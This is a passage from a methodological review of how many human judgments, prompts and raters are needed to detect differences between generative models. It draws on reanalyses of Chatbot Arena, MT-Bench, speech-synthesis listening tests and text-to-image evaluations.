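Homan and colleagues treated every response as independent of the responses to other items, although real raters each answer many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues remove that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026). They also summarise their previous study, which extended the simulator to five datasets with categorical labels. More responses per item again gave more reliable comparisons than more items did. A budget of 1,000 responses or fewer, with more than 10 per item, was enough to capture the full distribution of human answers.

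The new study resamples real ratings from datasets that record who gave each one. It copies the human data to make model A, with the raters redrawn, and randomly changes a fraction of the responses to make model B. One simulation used DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people labelled for safety. Accuracy was how often a model's most common label for an item matched the most common human label. With 5,000 responses and 30% of model B's responses changed, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when the simulation tracked raters and 0.019 when it ignored them.

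On the toxicity data, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the budget for accuracy from 500 to 2,500 responses. Pandita and colleagues tested only a few budget sizes, so the increase may not be exactly fivefold, but the design effect for raters also predicts an increase. They recommend that dataset creators consider more annotators per item.

That recommendation is partly about the number of people in the study. In the DICES simulation that tracks raters, every selected rater answers every selected item, so $K$ is also the total number of raters. With one response per item, one person would supply all the human data. When the simulation ignored raters' identities, the best $K$ for MAE fell from 100 to 40. A pairwise test can avoid this trade-off by showing 1,000 people different prompts, which gives many raters and one rating per prompt.

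### Averages and item-by-item matches

The advice conflicts because the two tasks respond differently to noise within an item. A calculation with Homan and colleagues' MAE shows how.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of responses to one item. With $K$ responses each from the model and from people, the difference between their means has a standard deviation of $s = \sigma\sqrt{2/K}$. Even the perfect model A therefore has an expected error of about $0.8s$. If model B's mean is off by a small amount $\delta$, its expected error is larger by only about $0.4\,\delta^2/s$, because noise hides most of the shift. This gap has a standard deviation of about $0.75s$ from item to item. Over $N$ items, the expected result, measured in standard errors, is

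$$\frac{0.4\,\delta^2/s}{0.75\,s/\sqrt N} \approx 0.27\,\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{NK}\,\sqrt{K}.$$

For a fixed budget of $NK$ ratings, with $N$ items and $K$ ratings per item, the signal grows with $\sqrt K$, so quadrupling the ratings per item doubles the signal even though it leaves only a quarter of the items. The gain stops once the noise in an item's mean is smaller than the typical shift, because further ratings then add little and still reduce the number of items.

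The table shows the results of the full calculation for 2,500 responses, with $\sigma = 0.2$ and shifts spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, which is close to the toxicity setting. The last column gives the minimum detectable margin of a pairwise test with 2,500 judgments, a prompt correlation of 0.2 and a new rater for every judgment.

| Ratings per item | Items | Matching human answers: expected result in standard errors (higher is better) | Pairwise win rate: minimum detectable margin (lower is better) |
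|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 1.1 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 500 | 2.2 | 3.8 points |
| 25 | 100 | 3.7 | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 25 | 4.1 | 12.8 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2.9 | 28 points |

For matching human answers, the best design has somewhere between 50 and 100 ratings per item. This agrees with Homan and colleagues, whose curves for the toxicity data turn upwards before 500. For the win rate, one rating per prompt is best, and using 100 makes the minimum detectable margin more than four times as large.

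The calculation also explains the mixed results for Wins. When the shifts are small, model A's advantage in Wins grows with $K$ in the same way as its advantage in MAE. But an item can count for at most one win, so once model A is almost certain to win it, more ratings add almost nothing. The best $K$ therefore falls sooner when the models differ a lot.

Homan and colleagues' simulation also differs from a preference test because model B's responses shift upward as often as downward, which leaves their average essentially the same as model A's. A test of the averages would find almost nothing, however many items it used. With an overoptimised image model, the harm is that people like its outputs less on average. Unlike the simulation, a preference test also doesn't require the researcher to first estimate a human "correct answer" for each prompt.

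Homan and colleagues suggest adapting their method to generative models by dropping the human reference answers and simulating the ratings that each model's outputs receive. The best split between prompts and ratings per prompt would then depend on the new metric. If it were a mean rating or a win rate, their simulations should also show that adding prompts helps more than adding ratings per prompt.

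Pandita and colleagues found that one rating per item was best for accuracy on the toxicity data, while 40 were best on DICES, whether or not they tracked raters. This may be because accuracy depends on each item's most common label. One rater usually gives that label when nearly everyone agrees, but finding it takes many raters when opinion is split. The study doesn't test this explanation, and other differences between the datasets could matter.

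*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the best way to allocate an annotation budget depends on the objective. It cites work showing that, under particular assumptions, labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones when the budget for binary comparisons is large.

A preference study can still need many ratings per prompt if the goal is to learn about individual prompts, for example to find which ones got worse responses after training or to check whether a proxy reward predicted how people's votes would split on each one. A developer who also wants an overall comparison of the models could spend most of the budget on single ratings of new prompts and collect repeated ratings on a smaller set.

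### A listening study planned by simulation

*A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to choose the size of a pairwise study of 24 systems that turn piano recordings into sheet music. Listeners heard part of an original recording and two computer renderings of the transcriptions, then chose the rendering that matched it better, with no option to call a tie.

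Before recruiting, the researchers simulated studies in which each participant completed 30 trials. They counted a simulated study as successful if the overall ranking and the top five systems were stable and different methods of combining the votes agreed.

| Participants | Judgments | Share of 300 simulated studies that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,200 | 0.763 |
| 60 | 1,800 | 0.870 |
| 80 | 2,400 | 0.920 |
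| 100 | 3,000 | 0.947 |

Eighty participants was the smallest tested number that reached the target of 0.90. The researchers aimed for 100 to allow for dropouts and careless answers, and 106 people completed the study. The researchers paid them a total of $1,060 for 3,180 judgments.

Wang and colleagues call the success rate "power", but they state that it is the probability of recovering a ranking, not of rejecting a null hypothesis. The difference matters because their systems varied greatly in quality. In the fitted Bradley–Terry model, the best system would beat the worst about 98% of the time. A study can recover most of such a ranking without determining which of two closely matched systems is better.

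The judgments were spread over 276 pairs of systems, or about 12 per pair. If all the systems were close and the judgments independent, the standard error of a difference in strength would be 0.17 in log-odds, which is larger than the 0.10 difference between the second- and third-placed systems. The minimum detectable margin between two named systems would be about 12 points, and detecting a two-point loss with this design would take about 113,000 judgments. The design was reasonable for checking whether automatic metrics rank 24 systems as listeners do, but its 80 participants are not a guide to how many a developer would need to compare two checkpoints.

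### Simulations with guessed variances

The account of the music simulation omits the assumed system strengths and the assumed variation in preferences between recordings and listeners. It reports a 95% interval of 0.890 to 0.950 for the success rate with 80 participants. This interval covers only the random error from running 300 simulations. Running 30,000 would reduce it to about a tenth of its width, but wouldn't make the assumed strengths or variances more accurate.

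The software can't check those variances, and errors in them can substantially change the simulated power. Suppose a developer plans 400 prompts with five ratings each, uses a new rater for every judgment, and wants to detect a three-point loss. Simulated power would be about 69% with a prompt correlation of 0.05, 52% with 0.2 and 38% with 0.4. If the prompt correlation is 0.2 but each rater judges 50 pairs, a rater correlation of 0.05 lowers power from 52% to 26%.

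Homan and colleagues fitted their simulator to real datasets, most of which have between three and six ratings per item. They chose the families of distributions by looking at histograms, but no item had enough ratings to show the shape of its distribution, so they assumed a form of the normal distribution. Their results for 100 responses per item depend on that assumption.

Resampling real ratings avoids having to assume a distribution, but it can only reuse opinions that were already collected. The toxicity dataset has five ratings per comment, so when Pandita and colleagues draw 20 or more for one comment, they repeat the same few people's answers. DICES has 123 raters on every conversation, which makes it much better evidence about large numbers of ratings. Riley and colleagues had three ratings per translation, so they could compare one rating with two but couldn't test ten. They also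 caution that their raters were experts who knew the task well and that results may differ for other raters.

When new prompts cost little, a wrong guess about the correlations changes the number of judgments needed but not the advice to collect one rating per prompt. None of these simulations estimates the correlations for choices between two images, videos or audio clips. Estimating them requires real preference data in which several people judge the same prompts and each person judges many prompts.

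## Reanalyses and replications of collected human judgments

The sample-size calculations assume a margin between models and a degree of clustering among judgments, and researchers have reanalysed or repeated enough human comparisons to check both. Margins between separately developed models are usually far larger than two points. In speech tests that Google researchers repeated, the variance of a preference score was nearly three times what independent judgments would give. For images and video, there are very few estimates of how much variation comes from prompts, raters or seeds.

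### Margins between released models

Lee's January 2026 preprint reanalyses votes on 34 pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes. In half the pairs, one chatbot won at least 82% of the votes, a margin of 32 points over an even split. Detecting a 32-point margin with 90% power takes 26 judgments. Six of the 34 pairs (17.6%) had margins of ten points or less. The median margin among those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 judgments to detect with the same power.

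Lee also examines MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions on which people compared chatbots' answers. Three of the 15 chatbot pairs had margins of ten points or less. The median of those three margins was 3.7 points, which takes 1,878 judgments to detect with 90% power. The table gives Lee's estimates with 95% bootstrap intervals, and its last column converts each margin and its interval into the number of judgments needed for 90% power.

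| Collection | Position among pairs | Margin (95% interval) | Judgments (range implied by the interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Lowest tenth | 0.082 (0.057–0.186) | 395 (76–809) |
| Chatbot Arena | Lowest quarter | 0.190 (0.088–0.264) | 73 (38–339) |
| Chatbot Arena | Median | 0.321 (0.216–0.371) | 26 (19–56) |
| MT-Bench | Lowest tenth | 0.047 (0.007–0.230) | 1,175 (50–53,600) |
| MT-Bench | Lowest quarter | 0.187 (0.037–0.285) | 75 (32–1,919) |
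| MT-Bench | Median | 0.285 (0.181–0.403) | 32 (16–80) |

The intervals are widest for the smallest margins, which matter most for planning. With 15 pairs, the lowest tenth of margins depends on one or two pairs. The bootstrap also treats the pairs as independent, although the same chatbots appear in several, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. Lee notes that pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes, so the well-sampled pairs are unrepresentative. The margin between two checkpoints from one training run is likely to be smaller than that between two companies' chatbots.

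Lee reports margins of ten points or less for 14.2% of image comparisons from Pick-a-Pic and 41% of code comparisons. These percentages aren't comparable with the 17.6% for Chatbot Arena. The image figure is 710 out of 5,016 cells, where a cell is one prompt combined with one pair of models and has at least ten decisive judgments. The code figure is 27 out of 66 pairs of models, again with at least ten judgments each. (The preprint describes the code data as covering ten models, which can form only 45 pairs.)

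Ten judgments are too few to classify a margin this way. Two equal models would show a margin above ten points 34% of the time. A model with a true win rate of 70% would show a margin of ten points or less, also 34% of the time. Among the close cells and pairs, the median margins were 4.5 points for images and 4.9 for code. Lee's formula gives about 1,300 and 1,100 judgments for these margins, while the preprint's figures are 1,600 and 1,364.

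The image figure is more useful as evidence of clustering. If a cell's true win rate were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, roughly a fifth of cells would have margins of ten points or less. Only 14% did, so judgments in the same cell agreed strongly. An even spread corresponds to an intraclass correlation of one third, and the actual correlation may be higher. But it includes the average difference between the two models as well as the effects of the prompt and the particular images. It also includes a user's taste if that user supplied most of a cell's judgments. The average difference between models would be close to zero for two checkpoints of nearly equal quality.

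### A test of clustering with almost no repeated prompts

Lee compared ordinary standard errors with errors that allow for clustering by prompt. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.000 and was below 1.001 for 99% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, and the preprint concludes that correlation is negligible. However, over 99.9% of the prompt clusters contained a single vote, and only one contained two. With one vote per prompt, the two standard errors are almost identical however much the prompts differ, so the result doesn't show whether correlation is negligible in a study that collects ten ratings per prompt. Lee didn't test for clustering by voter.

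The preprint also contains a calculation that makes correlation look far more damaging than it usually is. Detecting a five-point margin with 90% power takes 1,051 independent judgments, and Lee calculates that a correlation of just 0.001 makes this power unattainable. The calculation places all the judgments in one cluster, as if they all concerned the same prompt. Even unlimited judgments would then be equivalent to only $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$ independent ones. A correlation of 0.001 would have little effect on a study with hundreds of prompts and raters.

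### Do curated questions reduce the variance?

Lee calculated a win rate for each prompt and estimated the variance of these rates across prompts as 0.102 for Chatbot Arena and 0.066 for MT-Bench. Lee attributes this 1.5-fold reduction to curated benchmarks and argues that it makes differences between models easier to detect.

On Chatbot Arena, a prompt with a single vote has a win rate of either 0 or 1, and the variance of these win rates is $p(1-p)$ whether or not the prompts differ. Lee's estimate of the variance within Arena prompts is 0.000 because one vote can't differ from its own average. MT-Bench has several votes per question, so some of the noise averages out. If prompts made no difference at all, using two votes per question instead of one would halve the apparent variance between prompts. The 1.5-fold ratio could therefore arise without any benefit from curation. The earlier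 estimate that more uniform prompts could lower the detection limit for 200 prompts from 4.4 to 3.6 points was based on this ratio, so it has little support.

Lee's margins don't support the claim either, since MT-Bench has the smaller margin at all three positions in the table above. An appendix that compares the two collections at equal sample sizes favours MT-Bench, but it appears to include many more Arena pairs than the 34 in the main analysis. Any difference could come from which chatbots people compared rather than the questions.

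### Squared margins lose the direction of preference

Lee's theory measures how far a vote's distribution is from a fair coin toss, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a margin of $\delta$ this is about $2\delta^2$. The total over $N$ votes, which the preprint calls the KL budget, is therefore

$$K \approx 2\sum_{t=1}^{N}\delta_t^2,$$

or $2N$ times the mean squared margin. The preprint states that a large enough budget is both necessary and, up to a constant factor, sufficient for detecting a difference.

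The first half is correct. For any test, the probability of a false positive plus the probability of a miss is at least $\tfrac12 e^{-K}$. But this bound is loose. With a 5% false-positive rate and a 20% chance of missing a two-point loss, the bound gives a minimum of 870 judgments, while the one-sided binomial test needs about 3,900.

The claim that the budget is sufficient is false because squaring the margins removes the direction of each preference. Suppose the newer model wins 70% of judgments on half the prompts and 30% on the other half. The mean squared margin is 0.04, so 1,000 votes have a budget of about 80, which makes the lower limit on the errors negligible. Yet the overall win rate is exactly 50%. If a researcher collects one vote on each of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts without knowing each prompt's type, the results have the same distribution as 1,000 tosses of a fair coin,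 so no test can tell the two apart.

Lee's proof avoids this by weighting each vote according to the true margin on its prompt. A researcher would have to know those margins before running the test, and would then have no need to run it. Repeated votes on the same prompts could show that the models differ on individual prompts, but a quality reversal concerns which model people prefer overall.

The theorem that proportional sampling is the best way to spread judgments over prompt types also uses squared margins, so it concerns detecting a difference in either direction on at least one type. A simpler reason to sample in proportion is that the plain win rate then estimates the average preference over the intended mix of prompts. When Lee replayed collected votes, Lee's two-stage alternative brought no average improvement on Chatbot Arena and raised average power on MT-Bench only from 6.7%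 to 8.1%.

The binomial formula doesn't depend on any of these claims. Lee's data also support the warning that some real comparisons need hundreds or thousands of judgments. The frequency of such comparisons is much less certain. Even if the 34 Arena pairs were independent, finding six close ones would be compatible with a true share of close pairs from about 7% to 35%.

### Repeating speech tests

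A replication can show directly whether reported standard errors are large enough. In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) repeated listening tests of synthetic speech that Google had run during the previous year. In a preference test, a listener heard two samples and rated which was better on a scale from −3 to +3, where 0 meant about the same. In an opinion-score test, a listener heard one sample and rated its naturalness from 1 to 5.

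The researchers looked for cases where Google had compared two systems in a preference test and had also collected opinion scores for each system on the same test items. They sorted these cases by whether each method had found a significant difference and took ten from each of the four combinations. Some opinion-score tests belonged to more than one case, so the 40 cases involved 113 distinct tests. The researchers repeated these tests on the same sets of roughly 1,000 items, with one rating per item.

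Camp and colleagues report a correlation of 0.975 between the original and repeated preference scores, and 0.81 between their rankings. Differences between two systems' opinion scores were less repeatable, with a correlation of 0.835 for the differences and 0.60 for their rankings. Direct comparison therefore looks more reliable, although the intervals for the two rank correlations overlap. Camp and colleagues also report score changes, but not how often the preferred system changed. Close comparisons could sometimes reverse even with a correlation of 0.975, because a few large differences can dominate the correlation.

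If a test's standard error is $s$, the expected absolute difference between two runs is $2s/\sqrt\pi$, or about $1.13s$. Camp and colleagues used this relation to compare the standard errors with the actual changes.

| | Preference tests | Opinion scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute change between runs | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| Expected if ratings were independent | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Expected with clustering by listener | 0.045–0.046 | 0.068–0.069 |

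The ordinary standard errors were too small by a factor of 1.67 for preferences and 2.83 for opinion scores. Squaring these factors gives design effects of about 2.8 and 8. With a design effect of 2.8, 1,000 preference judgments carry as much information as about 360 independent ones, and the minimum detectable margin rises from 4.4 to 7.4 points. An ordinary test at the 5% level would find a significant difference between equal systems about 24% of the time. These figures assume that the design effect for scores from −3 to +3 also applies to wins and losses.

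The design effect would be slightly larger for new sentences. Because both runs used the same items, differences between items couldn't make their results diverge. The ordinary standard error includes this variation, so with independent raters the runs should have agreed more closely than it predicted. They agreed less closely, which means the listener effects more than offset the missing item variation.

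Camp and colleagues also checked that the larger errors weren't caused merely by resampling in groups. When they randomly assigned the opinion ratings to groups of the same sizes, the estimated errors fell almost to the ordinary ones. The larger errors therefore reflect real similarity between ratings from the same listener. The correction was less successful at predicting which preference tests would change most. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.45 to 0.48 with the actual changes, compared with 0.59 for the ordinary estimates.

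The contrast between preferences and opinion scores may come partly from how strictly people grade. In *ParsVoice* (2025), an evaluation of Persian speech synthesis, men gave an average of 4.30 out of 5 for how closely a synthetic voice matched the original speaker, while women gave 3.82. A strict listener gives every system a lower opinion score, but that strictness cancels when the same person compares two systems. The listener's tendency to favour one system's style still affects a preference test.

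### Changes in raters and the width of intervals

Even a clustered standard error covers only the variation between the people in the study. *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations* (Finkelstein, Camp and Clark, 2023) identifies two other sources of error, which are how a test selects its raters and how an individual rater's behaviour changes over time. A standard confidence interval for one test can't include them. A developer who tests one checkpoint against the base model in March and another in June could therefore mistake a change in raters for a change in quality. Comparing the two checkpoints directly avoids this, because each rater judges both at the same time.

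Finkelstein and colleagues found that giving each rater fewer tasks improved reproducibility at no extra cost. In the earlier example with a new prompt for every judgment, reducing each rater's workload from 50 judgments to 25 would lower the design effect from 3.45 to 2.2, but the study would need twice as many raters for the same total number of judgments. Recruiting and training the extra raters can be expensive.

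Yasuda and Toda (2023), in *Analysis of mean opinion scores in subjective evaluation of synthetic speech*, calculated how many ratings are needed for a confidence interval of a given width. For an average at 80% of a five-point scale, they found that an interval of ±0.1 needs about 1,000 ratings and one of ±0.03 needs about 11,000. They also examined 175 speech systems from the VoiceMOS Challenge, a competition to predict human ratings. The systems had an average of 227 ratings each, and the intervals of neighbouring systems overlapped heavily.

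The normal approximation makes intervals too narrow, but the effect is tiny at ±0.1, where the approximation requires 983 ratings and the exact calculation requires 1,000. Clustering is a much larger problem, because both numbers assume independent ratings. With the design effect of eight from Google's opinion-score tests, the same interval would take about 8,000 ratings.

Yasuda and Toda also rank one system above another only when the two systems' intervals don't overlap, the same strict rule that Anand and colleagues used. This rule doubles the number of ratings needed if the two sets of ratings are independent and equally precise. Yasuda and Toda recommend direct comparisons for future tests, partly because people make them faster and with less noise.

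### Measured intraclass correlations

Few studies publish the correlations that a sample-size calculation needs, but agreement between raters gives a rough estimate. If two people judge the same pair of outputs and neither side wins much more often overall, they agree with probability $A = (1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judgments of people who see the same prompt and the same seeds. Therefore, $\rho = 2A - 1$.

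*MSBench* (2026), a benchmark for videos made of several scripted shots, had annotators judge the same 30 pairs of videos. Two annotators agreed in 77.0% of the 74 cases where neither called a tie, which implies a correlation of 0.54. The 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.73, and would be wider if it accounted for repeated use of the same 30 pairs. Some of this agreement could also come from differences in quality between the systems compared. If the typical margin between two systems was 25 points, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.25, which would be absent when comparing two checkpoints of similar quality.

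*ParsVoice* gives a reliability of 0.819 for naturalness grades averaged over seven listeners, estimated with crossed effects for clips and raters. A standard formula converts the reliability $r$ of an average over $k$ ratings into that of a single rating:

$$\rho = \frac{r}{k-(k-1)r}.$$

The result is 0.39 for naturalness, 0.38 for intelligibility and 0.17 for similarity to the original speaker. These figures describe grades of single clips, so they include difficulty shared across systems, which would largely cancel in a comparison of two systems.

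| Study | Judgments | Two people, same item | One person, different items |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MSBench* | Video preferences | 0.54 | – |
| Lee, from Pick-a-Pic | Image preferences | about one third or more | – |
| Camp and colleagues | Speech preferences | – | 0.03–0.16 |
| *ParsVoice* | Speech grades | 0.17–0.39 | – |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Story preferences | 0.03 | about 0.07 |

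Only the last row comes from a model that estimates both correlations for preferences, and those preferences are about text. The range for Camp and colleagues is derived from their clustered errors, assuming 50 ratings per listener for the lower value and ten for the higher. The high values for video and images are the least suitable for comparing two close checkpoints because they include differences in average quality between systems.

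Estimates of the share of variance due to the seed are even harder to find. *TIQA* (2026) has a suitable design, with human scores for 1,500 images from ten generators, 30 prompts and five seeds per combination. Within one generator and prompt, images that scored higher on lettering also tended to score higher overall, which suggests that people notice differences between seeds. But the analysis measures only this correlation, not the variance due to the seed. *Naïve PAINE* compares 20 images per prompt but has only automatic scores for them.

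The public preference data from the Indian speech study by Anand and colleagues could provide better estimates. In the published analysis, prompts affected the comparison, since Speech 2.8 HD ranked fifth overall but first on the stress-test sentences. The analysis also found that with 200 raters, a stable ranking of five or seven systems requires about 1,000 sentences. Neither result separates the effect of a sentence from that of a rater, but a crossed model could if the released data identify both.

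A developer can measure the correlation for a particular pair of checkpoints in a pilot. With two raters on each of 300 prompts, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.06. Without a pilot, the developer has to rely on the values in the table, which vary widely. At five ratings per prompt, a correlation of 0.03 raises the number of judgments needed by 12%, while 0.54 more than triples it. Collecting one rating per prompt avoids this uncertainty.

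## Surveys of published human evaluations

Four studies of human evaluations up to 2022 found that samples were usually too small to detect small differences and that papers often left out figures needed to calculate power. These studies describe past practice and mostly cover ratings on a scale rather than pairwise preferences. Some recent preference tests are much larger, but even one with 2,000 prompts may be unable to detect a two-point loss among people in general if it relies on a few raters.

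### Text-to-image papers from 2017 to 2022

*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 papers, mostly from computer-vision conferences. Seventeen used only automatic metrics. The table shows what the other 20 reported about their human evaluations.

| Detail | Papers that reported it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Number of samples | 18 |
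| Number of raters | 11 |
| Ratings per sample | 4 |
| Payment | 3 |
| Raters' qualifications | 2 |
| Agreement between raters | 0 |

Readers can't work out how many judgments a study collected if they know the number of samples but not the number of ratings per sample. Without a measure of agreement, they also can't estimate how much information repeated ratings of the same sample add. Many of the papers used fewer than 100 samples per model. In a preference test with one independent judgment per sample, that would give a minimum detectable margin of at least 14 points.

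Otani and colleagues also ran their own evaluation, in which three people graded each image from 1 to 5 for realism and for how well it matched its caption. They used 1,000 captions and four image models, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of captions to find how many were needed for a stable ranking. The paper gives the number as more than 500 samples in one passage and more than 100 prompts in another.

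The sizes of the differences may explain this. The two closest models on realism differed by 0.39 standard deviations, and the two closest on matching the caption differed by 0.18. To detect these differences with 80% power, a standard test comparing two separate groups of images would need about 100 images per model for realism and 480 for caption matching. Both figures depend on how far apart these four models were, so neither is a general rule.

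A second experiment varied the number of raters. Sixty people graded real photographs and generated images for 13 captions, and small samples of their grades sometimes favoured the generated images. The researchers had chosen captions on which earlier raters disagreed, so the experiment probably overstates how unstable a typical study's results are. It also can't show how many raters a study of new prompts needs, because every sample used the same 13 captions.

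The choice of raters also affected the scores. In a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, Otani and colleagues had workers rate the realism of 100 photographs and 100 generated images. Workers who met only the age and experience requirements scored the photographs an average of 0.97 points higher than the generated images. Among workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification, the difference was 1.93 points, and they agreed with one another far more.

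Careless raters would shrink a preference margin in the same way. If one fifth of judgments are random, the margin falls by a fifth and the study needs 56% more judgments for the same power. If the margin falls by half, it needs four times as many. A paper that doesn't report how it selected raters therefore omits a factor that affects power, even though the sample-size formula has no term for it.

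### Listener numbers in speech synthesis

*Are we using enough listeners?* (Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter, 2015) counted the listeners in speech-synthesis studies from Interspeech 2014. Of 24 studies with preference tests, ten used no more than ten listeners, five used 11 to 20, and two didn't give the number. Studies that asked for grades were similar, with 13 out of 22 using 20 listeners or fewer.

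With a rater correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier examples, the minimum detectable margin with ten listeners would be about 10 points, even if each listener made an unlimited number of judgments, all on new sentences. With 30 listeners, it would be 5.7 points.

Wester and colleagues recommend at least 30 listeners and 150 judgments for each average score. They based this on grades from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a comparison of ten speech synthesisers and natural speech. Rankings from 30 paid listeners correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from all 194 participants, but two pairs of systems often swapped places.

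A preference test with 30 listeners making five judgments each would have a minimum detectable margin of about 12.5 points at the same rater correlation. Wester and colleagues warn that detecting small differences may require much more data. They also advise collecting more data when listeners take part online, because the online volunteers in their data distinguished fewer systems than the same number of paid listeners in sound-isolated booths.

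### Power in language research

Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a conference on language processing. In each comparison, people rated a new model and the best existing one. About 69% of the experiments used 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. The papers omitted the number of ratings per item for 34% of experiments and the total number of raters for 28%.

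The most common design had three raters and 100 items. To estimate its power, Card and colleagues fitted mixed models to several large sets of human ratings and simulated new experiments from the fitted variances. With the higher variances, which were typical of most datasets, the design had less than 80% power unless the models differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale. Even with the lower variances, it had too little power to detect a difference of one twentieth of the scale. Detecting that difference with 100 items took ten or more ratings per item.

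Card and colleagues conclude that researchers should use more raters per item. In their simulations, as in the DICES one, every rater grades every item, so adding ratings per item also adds raters. The table separates these two changes for a preference test, with a prompt correlation of 0.2 and a rater correlation of 0.05.

| Prompts | Raters | Total judgments | Minimum detectable margin |
|---|---|---|---|
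| 100 | 3, each judging every prompt | 300 | 20 points |
| 100 | 10, each judging every prompt | 1,000 | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 10, each judging 100 prompts | 1,000 | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 100, each judging 10 prompts | 1,000 | 5 points |

With only ten raters, moving from 100 prompts to 1,000 gains little because differences between raters account for most of the remaining error.

Papers with smaller samples also tended to report slightly larger differences. This can happen when researchers publish mainly significant results, but the correlation here was too weak to conclude that they did (p = 0.32).

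### Machine-translation comparisons

Wei and colleagues analyzed 4,004 comparisons that Microsoft collected over two years. They looked for the difference in average grade above which at least 95% of comparisons were significant. In nine of the ten language pairs with the most comparisons, the median difference between systems was below this threshold. The exception was Japanese to English, where the median was 3.2 points on the 100-point scale and the threshold was 2.9.

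Wei and colleagues call the threshold a minimum detectable effect, but they calculated it from observed differences, so it is closer to the critical effect size. They report a standard deviation of about 29 points for a similar collection of grades. With that standard deviation and 600 grades per system, an observed difference of about 3.3 points would be just significant, while a true difference would have to be about 4.8 points to give 80% power. The thresholds, including the 3.8 points for English to French, probably make the comparisons look more sensitive than they were.

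They also considered using automatic scores to remove some of the noise from human grades. In two of the three datasets, even a perfect automatic score would have helped only as much as collecting 20% to 30% more grades. Making half of the past comparisons reliably significant would have taken at least twice as many grades.

### Three recent designs

Three studies from 2026 illustrate how much the design of preference tests can differ. They aren't a representative sample of the field, so they can't show whether practice has improved.

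In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies*, Ye, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a program that rewrites prompts before they reach an image generator. Fifteen annotators compared the resulting images with those from five other methods on 2,000 prompts. They could choose a tie, and the researchers used the majority vote for each pair.

*Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* used 200 prompts and three forced choices per pair of images. For each prompt, the researchers compared an image from each of three models with an image from one of the other two. The new model won 56.8% of its judgments, but this figure combines results against two opponents, so it isn't the win rate against either one.

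In the third example, from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, seven readers judged 20 pairs of short stories for each matchup.

The table uses the same correlations for all three, 0.2 for prompts and 0.05 for raters. It treats every answer as an individual non-tied judgment, since a majority vote changes what the test measures. The first row assumes three judgments per pair, and the second assumes 50 per rater.

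| Study | Judgments | Margin if independent | Allowing for prompts | Allowing for prompts and raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 6,000 | 1.8 points | 2.1 points | 8.4 points |
| *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* | 600 | 5.7 points | 6.8 points | 11.2 points |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | 140 | 11.8 points | 17.6 points | 21.0 points |

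The largest study loses the most precision because each annotator makes 400 judgments. If all 15 annotators judged every pair, the total would rise to 30,000 judgments, but the last figure would fall only from 8.4 to 8.2 points. Because the first and third studies have so few raters, their true figures would be somewhat higher.

Treating annotators as a sample from a larger population can change a paper's conclusion. When Ye and colleagues asked which image matched the original prompt better, their method beat one based on GPT-4o in 42% of majority verdicts and lost in 35%. The win rate excluding ties is 54.5%, and the paper reports a confidence interval that excludes 50%. If the annotators are treated as a sample and the rater correlation is 0.05, the standard error is about 3 points and the interval includes 50%. The paper's conclusion would hold if the correlation were near zero, so a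 reader needs its actual value to judge the result.

### What a paper needs to report

Otani and colleagues provide a template for reporting human evaluations that includes the number of captions, ratings per item, raters and the agreement between them. A pairwise test needs a few more details:

- the number of prompts, how the researchers chose them, and how many pairs of outputs they generated for each prompt
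- the number of judgments on each pair of outputs
- the number of raters and how many judgments each one made
- the wins, losses and ties for each pair of models, before any majority vote
- the prompt and rater variances for each pair of models, or at least the agreement between raters
- the rules for selecting raters and excluding answers
- the planned sample size, the number of times the researchers tested the results, and any rule for stopping early

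The average number of judgments per rater isn't enough to calculate the design effect if some raters make many more judgments than others. Suppose 40 raters make 2,000 judgments, an average of 50 each. If half of them make 10 judgments each and the other half make 90 each, the design effect is the same as if every rater had made 82. Otani and colleagues limited the number of tasks per person in their evaluation for a similar reason.

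Agreement statistics give a rough estimate of the prompt correlation. Ye and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.40 for visual appeal and 0.43 for matching the prompt. These values suggest a prompt correlation of about 0.4, twice the value in the table, although using 0.4 would barely change the 8.4 points. The rater correlation, which matters more in that study, can't be estimated from these values.

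Agreement should also be measured on the two models that the test compares. In Otani and colleagues' evaluation, agreement on realism was 0.41 for one set of captions and 0.13 for a harder set. They suggest that the harder captions caused the drop, but the first set also included real photographs, which scored far higher than any model's images, and such large differences increase measured agreement.

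Card and colleagues recommend publishing anonymised judgments. If each record identifies the prompt, the pair of outputs, the rater and the answer, a reader can recalculate the standard error under different assumptions.

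## Human tests of reward-optimised image, video and audio models

People clearly prefer some image models after reward training, but other models produce ruined pictures as their proxy reward rises. The four human tests examined here are large enough to detect differences that large, but none could reliably detect a loss of two to five points. All four used images, so they provide only indirect evidence about video, speech and music.

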